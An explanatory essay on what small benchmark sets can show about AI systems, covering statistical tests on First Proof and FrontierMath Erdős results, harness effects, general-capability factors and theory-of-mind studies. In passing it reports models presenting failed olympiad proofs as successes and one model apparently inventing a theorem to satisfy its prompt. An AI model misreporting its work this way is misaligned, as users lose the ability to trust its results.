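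Ten problems can also establish little. The exact test finds no significant difference between ProofCouncil's nine successes and GPT-6 Astra's seven. Siege declined problem 9, the only one ProofCouncil missed, so ProofCouncil solved everything Siege did and six more, a 6–0 split with a p-value of 0.031. If one of Siege's three successes had been on problem 9, the split would have been 7–1 and the p-value 0.070.

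Five systems make ten pairs to compare, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for p-values to 0.005. ProofCouncil's lead of 60 percentage points over Siege does not meet this threshold. Only the 9–0 split between ProofCouncil and Humanize does, with a p-value of 0.004.

### Unequal budgets, tools and prompts

All five systems had 24 hours, but other conditions differed. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web. GPT-6 Astra ran at "max" reasoning effort and Siege's model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran at "high", but each company defines these labels for itself. Siege's lower score is poor evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 is worse at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, because the two entrants also differed in software, effort setting, web access and willingness to answer.

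A shared time limit does not equalise spending either. In the second batch, one ProofCouncil run cost about as much as 27 runs of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Someone would still have to pick out the correct proofs from those 27 attempts, and a harness is partly meant to do that without a human. A comparison at equal cost would therefore need an automatic way to choose among the attempts.

The time a system is given can affect its score, as can the money spent on it. The ordinary version of ChatGPT 5.5 solved none of the ten problems in 30 minutes, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five, taking 5.8 hours for the nine problems whose times were logged. The organisers had chosen problems that the ordinary version failed, which exaggerates the difference. The longer time and the stronger model may both have contributed to the rest of the difference.

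The wording of a prompt can affect how a system handles a problem it cannot solve. The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". This may have led the model to invent the theorem in its answer to problem 4, though nobody compared it with a different prompt. Under the second batch's rules, an invented proof received the same verdict as an admission of failure. If wrong proofs lost marks, the same instruction could lower a system's score.

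Companies may also update a model or its default settings during a test without changing the product's name, so a system tested in June may not be the one on sale in July. In Davis and Aaronson's test, any change to GPT-4 between the first Wolfram Alpha runs and the later Code Interpreter runs would have looked like a difference between the plug-ins. First Proof reduced this risk by running all its systems within five days in the second batch and within four days in the third.

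Comparisons between the batches are even weaker. OpenAI's directly tested model went from five correct answers out of ten to seven, but the model and the problems had both changed, and the third batch allowed problems with longer proofs (up to 12 pages instead of 8). Fisher's exact test, the usual one for two separate sets, gives a p-value of 0.65 for this difference. These two scores alone don't show that the newer model is better, though other evidence may well do so.

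### Is the difference due to the model or the harness?

A tester can attribute a difference to the model only if both models run in the same harness, with the same tools and budget. To attribute it to the harness, the tester has to keep the model fixed. Most First Proof comparisons change both the model and the harness.

Moonshot comes close to testing a harness alone, because it used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model. It passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better, but it also called models from Google and Anthropic, so its extra passes could have come from those models, from the way it organised the work, or from both.

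Three systems in the third batch used GPT-6 Astra: ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, and MerLean solved four. MerLean's lower score suggests that a harness does not necessarily improve a model, but luck could account for the difference. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that MerLean did, they would differ on only three problems, giving a p-value of 0.25. ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also hard to attribute to its harness alone, because ProofCouncil could call GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from other companies.

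*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models the same 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the same published harness and a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, which leaves little room for marking error. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. These conditions were much more even than First Proof's, but a 2–0 split still has a p-value of 0.5.

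A shared harness can also hold one model back. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. A rival that scored 80% in the standard harness would be ahead if both models used that harness, but behind if GPT-6 Astra used OpenAI's software instead.

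Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that evaluations of AI in research mathematics should assess the whole "versioned workflow", including the tools, resources and any human help used. That is usually the relevant comparison for someone choosing a product, since a customer can use OpenAI's adapter and has no reason to prefer the standard harness. Someone who wants to know which company trained the better model needs results from several harnesses. If the models' ranking changes between harnesses, neither model is simply better.

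## What does a perfect score or a complete failure show?

A system that fails one problem in twenty has about a one in five chance of solving all 30 problems in a random sample, and a system that solves only one in twenty has the same chance of solving none of them.

### The interval at either end of the scale

If a system would solve a share p of all the problems in the target population, the chance that it solves n random ones without a failure is pⁿ. A 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% on each side. After a perfect score, its lower end is therefore the value of p at which a perfect score has a probability of 2.5%:

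pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

This gives a lower limit of 88% for a score of 30 out of 30 and 69% for 10 out of 10. (The Wilson interval gives slightly higher limits, 89% and 72%.) By the first calculation, a system that solves none of 30 problems might be able to solve up to 12% of the population, and one that solves none of ten might be able to solve up to 31%.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. It asks only how high the failure rate q could be, so it puts the whole 5% on one side:

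(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. After n problems without a failure, the true failure rate may be as high as about 3/n. This approximation slightly overestimates the upper limit, but the error is noticeable only on very small sets.

| Problems, all solved | Lowest true success rate in the 95% interval | Highest failure rate, one-sided | Rule of three |
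|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 69% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 88% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 96% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 1.0% | 1% |

Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 independent problems without a single failure. If 30 problems are variants on a few themes and provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

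GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems that Chandra and colleagues collected, which gives a Wilson interval of about 90% to 99.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. No system solved the problem that Astra missed, so Astra solved every problem that Opus did and three more. This 3–0 split has a p-value of 0.25. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and its 15–0 split with Astra has a p-value of about 0.00006.

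### Ceiling and floor

If two systems both score 100%, the problem set is too easy to show whether one is better. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports scores of 100% for both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 18 problems from three years of an informatics olympiad. Either one could be much better than the other at harder programming problems.

Two systems can both get perfect scores even if one fails much more often than the other on problems of the same difficulty. If one system fails 1% of problems and another fails 10%, both will solve ten out of ten about 32% of the time. Testing them on more problems of the same kind would eventually reveal this difference. If both systems could solve every problem of that kind, the tester would need harder ones to find any difference.

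When systems score close to perfect, a few errors in the answer key can affect the scores more than the systems' own mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it finally missed. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If they had relied on the original key, they would have reported a lower score than Astra earned.

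A review that starts from the answers marked wrong can raise a score but cannot lower it. The risk of an inflated score was small here because the answers were mostly numbers that are hard to guess. A wrong answer would have been marked correct only if the system and the expert had made the same mistake. Astra's one remaining failure is debatable. The problem asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

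A perfect score on hard problems does not guarantee success on easier ones. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter reports that ChatGPT-5-Instant, a fast model from 2025, correctly outlined a proof that half of all primes have the form x² + 3y², a result that takes students years of coursework to reach. But in dozens of attempts, he never saw it complete a proof that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor, a problem he sets for first-year students.

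### When one system wins 30–0

Suppose system A solves all 30 problems and system B solves none. If the two were equally good at these problems, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 537 million comparisons, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the problems were a random sample, A would solve at least 88% of the population and B at most 12%.

The choice of problems could still explain the result. On thirty requests to multiply two 20-digit numbers, a weak model with a calculator might beat a much stronger model without one 30–0. The calculator would be useless on thirty questions about the plots of novels, where the stronger model might win just as heavily. Whoever chose the problems need not have intended either outcome. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and 20% of 1,000 candidate problems can be solved by only one of them. Then A alone can solve about 100, enough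 for three separate sets of thirty that it would win 30–0.

A 30–0 result therefore supports the claim that A is better at problems like these. Deciding which other problems are similar enough to count requires judgement about the problems themselves, and the p-value doesn't help with that. This is why Davis and Aaronson said that even such a result would be a poor reason to call one plug-in better in general.

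### Does a win on one set carry over to others?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this caution can seem excessive. Epoch AI compared models' rankings across more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If this pattern also holds for hand-picked sets, a win on one is some evidence of a general lead.

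Researchers have often summarised this agreement with a single "general factor", a weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, traces part of this work to Ruan and colleagues, who in 2024 reduced a table of scores to a few such combinations and used them to predict models' performance, including as agents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one numerical scale. Epoch AI's general index uses this method.

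The general factor is large in every study, although its size depends on the models, the benchmarks and the method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variation in scores to it. A 2024 study that Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* attributes 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Zhu found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the model's average on the other eleven. This average predicted 77% of the variation for four benchmarks of professional and agentic work.

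A correlation of 0.73 is less decisive than it may sound. If the scores on two benchmarks follow a joint bell curve with ordinary correlation r, the chance that two randomly chosen models finish in the same order on both is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks corresponds to an r of about 0.75, which means they would agree on the better of two models about 77% of the time. Unrelated benchmarks would agree half the time. A large win should be a better guide than a narrow one, but the 77% figure comes from established benchmarks, and an author's favourite puzzles may be less typical of what models are asked to do.

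Much of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A general factor probably remains among models of the same age, but it may be considerably weaker.

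*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed release periods separately. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models released since September 2024, many of them specialised in reasoning, it accounted for 64%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was only 0.43. By the formula above, two models from this later period would keep the same order from one benchmark to another about 64% of the time. The later period includes only four models, so this result is suggestive at most.

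Differences between leading developers' models also follow a pattern that a single factor doesn't capture. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general score predicted. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

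General scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index is about three points wide, from 145.3 to 148.5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on that index by two points.

What a win shows also depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a win on almost any set of problems would be evidence that the winner has more of that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. A win on an unusual set of problems would then be little evidence of ability at anything else. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, although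 outsiders rarely know what that would be.

None of this helps to compare two systems built on the same model. The leaderboard that Zhu analysed runs every model in one harness, so its general factor describes differences between models that use the same tools. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and GPT-4 with Code Interpreter shared a model, so any difference between them had to come from the plug-ins or from chance. Different software around the same model can make a large difference to the score, even when the higher-scoring package costs less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher with OpenAI's software, at a cost of $19,000, than in the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000.

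So a 30–0 win is good evidence of a general lead if the winner is a much newer model than the loser. It is weaker evidence if the two are rival models released around the same time. If both systems use the same model with different tools, the general factor gives no reason to expect the lead to carry over to other problems.

### One success and one failure prove different things

A single verified success proves that a system can solve a particular problem under the conditions tested, however strange the problem is and however the tester chose it. A single failure disproves the claim that the system always succeeds, but it does not prove that the system cannot solve the problem. The failure may have resulted from chance, too small a budget, a poor prompt, the wrong tools or a refusal to try.

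*Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems*, a June 2026 account from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test for which 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions at least as complex as those in doctoral dissertations. Five models tried each question once, and 41 questions remained unsolved. After the best three models had made 20 more attempts, the number fell to 16. Two more powerful models then tried three times each, which left two unsolved. If the test had stopped after the first round, 41 questions would have seemed beyond AI's ability, although models went on to solve 39 of them.

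The rule of three also applies to repeated attempts at one problem. After 20 independent failures, a system might still succeed 14% of the time. Two runs with the same total can also solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems altogether, but only four of them in both runs.

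Some failures have little to do with ability. In Chandra and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer to one problem because it repeatedly hit its output limit, but solved it in a separate run without web search. GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible when it had no web search, and solved both when it could search. On the leaderboard for one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model got past the first level. But with a harness that retains the model's reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

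### Two open problems out of 68

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős set, and the other four models solved none. This lead is too small to rank Astra above them. By the rule of three, a model that solved none of 68 random problems could have a true success rate of up to 4.4%, which is higher than Astra's observed 2.9%.

Each of Astra's two solutions is an achievement in its own right. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. One of the two concerned infinite networks that are almost "bipartite", meaning that two colours are almost enough to colour the points so that linked points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that such a network might need infinitely many colours, however close to bipartite it was. Astra proved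 that three colours are always enough if the network is close enough to bipartite. Bloom calls his selection very personal, and seven of the problems concern the same kind of number set. These facts would matter in estimating how often Astra solves open problems, but they don't affect the proof.

The zeros are harder to interpret because each model had only one attempt per problem and might have found a correct argument but failed to formalise it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof about distances between points that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

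Astra solved one of the problems it was recorded as failing. In the benchmark run, it disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom had tracked its spending using another model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, the solution cost $405, which was over the $300 limit, so they did not count it.

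Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra make further attempts, some with larger budgets. Over all its attempts it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (almost bipartite networks) | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (distinct subset sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (trees in networks) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
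| 571 (networks that avoid a pattern) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, so its successes do not show that it could solve a typical problem on the list. But the failures do not show that the problems would remain too hard for AI. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

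Epoch AI suggests that a later model is presumably weaker at mathematics if it fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, but that depends on how reliably the earlier model solved the problem. Astra solved problem 74 every time, so a failure there would be evidence that the later model is weaker. A failure on problem 548 would be much weaker evidence, because a model exactly as good as Astra would fail about two times in three.

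### The 2025 Olympiad and what came after

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave leading models the six problems of the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The Olympiad asks for full proofs, unlike the AIME, on which the best models already matched top students. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of seven. All six models in the first round scored below 5%.

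Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and suggested that existing training methods might not be enough. Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the results in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. The low scores troubled them less than the fact that the models presented every failed proof as a success. They replied that anyone who objected that better prompts might have helped should provide the evidence.

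The result accurately described the models tested. Petrov and colleagues later extended the test to eleven models, and the seven weakest produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. The set could not rank those seven because their averages all fell between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42. Among them, o1-pro scored 1.2 points and o3-mini 0.9, although o1-pro cost about 200 times as much to run.

The result poorly predicted how later models would do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same problems, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30%. In July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal performance. Vatter notes that 46 of the world's best students had the same result, with almost full marks on five problems and at most one point on the sixth. The models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on that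 exam scored below 40%, so even in the same month, the failures of some models were weak evidence of what the best AI systems could do.

A year after the first test, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Olympiad (Enterprise DNA, 2026). A jury of three AI models marked its solutions, whereas human experts had marked the 2025 solutions. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark its own 2025 solutions, it gave them 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human experts. But none of the three AI markers they tried gave any model more than 57%, so such leniency would not explain a score of 95%.

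Davis and Marcus criticized the models' false claims of success. Higher scores alone do not answer that criticism, because it concerns the kind of mistake the models made. When Petrov and colleagues extended the test, they did find two exceptions, both o3 attempts at problem 2 that contained an admission that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

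## Can a small set show that one system understands a subject and the other does not?

Davis and Aaronson warned that even if one system solved every problem and the other solved none, that would be a poor reason to say that only the first understands the material. Whether any small set could support such a claim depends partly on what "understands" means.

Some of Davis's questions are about an eclipse seen from the moon. Someone who says that a system understands eclipses may mean only that it answers such questions reliably, even if the questioner moves the astronaut to the far side of the moon or swaps a solar eclipse for a lunar one. Testing this takes more answers, to problems that vary the details a memorized answer would depend on.

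Someone else may mean that the system has a correct internal model of the positions of the sun, earth and moon, and that its answers depend on that model. Answers are only indirect evidence of this. To test it directly, researchers would have to find the internal model, alter it, and check that the answers change as they should.

A third person may use "understands" to mean that the word "moon" means something to the system, as it does to people. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows a rulebook to write sensible replies in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. Philosophers can disagree about whether such a case involves understanding and still expect the same replies, so no exam score will settle their dispute.

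### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can often tell from a few questions whether a pupil has grasped an idea. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand things in only a small number of ways.

Suppose a teacher has taught a class that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Some pupils may think that any three-line poem counts, others that the middle line has eight syllables, and others that any short poem about nature counts. The teacher can detect all three mistakes with two questions.

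| What the pupil believes | Is a three-line nature poem with four syllables per line a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem about tax returns a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | No | Yes |
| Any three-line poem counts | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern is 5-8-5 | No | No |
| Any short nature poem counts | Yes | No |

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let X be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F is the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts for which

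if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

"Minimal" means that S would no longer work if any question were removed. In the example, either question alone would fail to rule out one of the false beliefs.

A program could have a misunderstanding that no pupil has. If it counted every hyphenated word as one syllable, it might answer both questions correctly and still misjudge other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend. They conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. (It would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.)

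### Models that could define a concept but not use it

To look for such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models, all now superseded, were Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

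Models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40% of the tasks in which they had to produce an example of it, and 40% of those in which they had to edit one. They got about 27% of the questions on recognising examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues reported this as a 55% failure rate because they doubled the error rate on this task, so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%.

The paper reports no human scores on these tasks. It gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but students also recite definitions they cannot apply. A definition is probably the easiest part of a concept to memorise, so stating it correctly is weak evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, and found that the model's later answers improved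 only modestly.

The formal definition is also very strict. It treats a model as having one fixed interpretation of a concept, so a single careless mistake after a perfect score on the keystone set would count as potemkin understanding. People make careless mistakes too, but the framework leaves those out of F.

The results don't clearly show which model understands the concepts better. Claude-3.5 failed 29% of the editing tasks and DeepSeek-R1 failed 52%, which suggests that Claude-3.5 had the better grasp. But in another test, each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged them in a separate query. Claude-3.5 contradicted itself about 30% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2%. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that either model understood more, depending on which test they chose.

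### A stored table of answers

A system can also pass a test because it contains the answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. Their machine searches the list for conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types its next line. It could reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

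The usual objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That answer may defend the philosophical argument, but the size of the table is still a good reason to think that a real system that can discuss anything is not just looking up its replies.

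A set of 30 published problems gives no such reassurance, since a table of 30 answers fits on a page or two. Suppose that a system with understanding would solve every problem in the set. A system without it would solve only 5% of new problems, but all of those whose answers it had stored. If the probability that the whole set leaked into the training data is c, then n correct answers out of n favour understanding by a factor of

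1/(c + (1 − c) × 0.05ⁿ)

If c is 10%, one correct answer gives a factor of 6.9, two give 9.8 and thirty give 10. Correct answers after the second add almost nothing, because a leak would explain them equally well. The factor cannot exceed 1/c, so the tester would learn more by halving the chance of a leak than by adding a thousand problems from the same source.

If a tester changes the numbers in a problem, a system can't reuse a stored answer, but the system can still use a stored method. A problem with six numbers, each with 100 possible values, has 10¹² versions, and one formula may solve them all. To find out whether a system knows when the formula applies, a tester has to change the situation as well as the numbers.

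### Failures that hide an ability

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns of the opposite mistake. He distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands may explain the dropped toys.

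Allowances of this kind can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Most of Firestone's examples of machines come from image recognition. Some programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seemed a mistake no person would make. But the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they picked the programs' labels more often than chance would predict.

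The same can happen with language models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 failed a *TheoPhysEval* problem because it reached its output limit. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do.

Such demands can reverse a comparison, as happened in a test of social understanding. The 2024 paper *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. One part used stories about a faux pas, in which someone makes an awkward remark without realising it. Llama 2 did better than people on these stories, and the GPT models did poorly.

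The original stories alone would have suggested that Llama 2 understood faux pas and GPT-4 did not. Follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant fact pointed to a different explanation. Llama 2's success seemed to come from a tendency to treat speakers as ignorant of the fact, which gives the right answer in every genuine faux pas story. The GPT models had made the right inferences but were too cautious to commit to a conclusion.

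### The dispute over false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children realise that other people can be wrong. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A child who understands Sam's position will say that Sam expects chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look in the basket when he returns.

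*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 such tasks. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's strongest model when the study began, solved 90%, and GPT-4 later solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that models might have acquired "theory of mind", the ability to track what others think and want, as a by-product of learning language.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two of these tasks in four ways each. In every new version, the character had no reason to hold the false belief. He then measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to attribute that belief to the character anyway.

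| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97% |
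| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman also asked a second question about each story, such as what Sam loves eating or where John will look. The wrong answer was again more likely than the right one in seven of the eight stories. The exception was the story with the transparent bag, but an accidental double space in the prompt made the wrong answer more likely there too.

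Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy products, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication.

In the revised paper *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski replied that a few white swans neither prove that black swans don't exist nor show how common they are. Eight stories that Ullman wrote himself can't show how often GPT-3.5 would fail on altered stories in general. But Ullman mainly wanted to know why the model had succeeded on the originals, and a few well-chosen failures can help answer that if they don't have some other cause.

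Kosinski proposed another cause for some of the errors: GPT-3.5 might not have understood transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found some support for this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's versions. But misunderstanding transparency would not explain why GPT-3.5 answered as if Mark had forgotten where he put the cat.

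The most useful result of the dispute was a better test. In the revised paper, each of the 40 tasks has eight stories. One involves a false belief, three are controls in which the character's belief is true (for example, because Sam looks inside the bag), and the other four repeat these with the two objects or places swapped. Each story has two questions, and a model has to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

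| Version of the test | GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Revised tasks with true-belief controls | 20% | 75% |

The two models were five points apart on the original tasks and 55 points apart on the new ones. A model that always answers as if people are wrong can pass the original tasks but will fail the controls. GPT-4's lead on the new tasks is therefore much better evidence of a difference in understanding than either of the original scores.

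The strict scoring also makes the difference look larger. If a model had the same chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would have to answer 98% of questions correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, and 90% to solve 20%. Real errors probably cluster in particular stories, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 got most of the answers wrong. Kosinski wrote that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds, but the figure for children comes from studies that usually scored less strictly.

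Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, were still not convinced that models have one, because models might have learned the general pattern of false-belief stories from their training data. The researchers asked for tasks with radically different patterns, and for several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

One such kind of evidence comes from inside a model. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about out-of-date photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs, and in tasks without natural language.

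This suggests that the model did more than memorise stories about Sally and her marble, but also that much of its success didn't depend on a special ability to reason about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has such an ability. No number of correct answers to false-belief questions could have revealed this mechanism, because a model with a specialised ability might have given the same answers.

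### What altered problems reveal about newer models

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to school arithmetic. They turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

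| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

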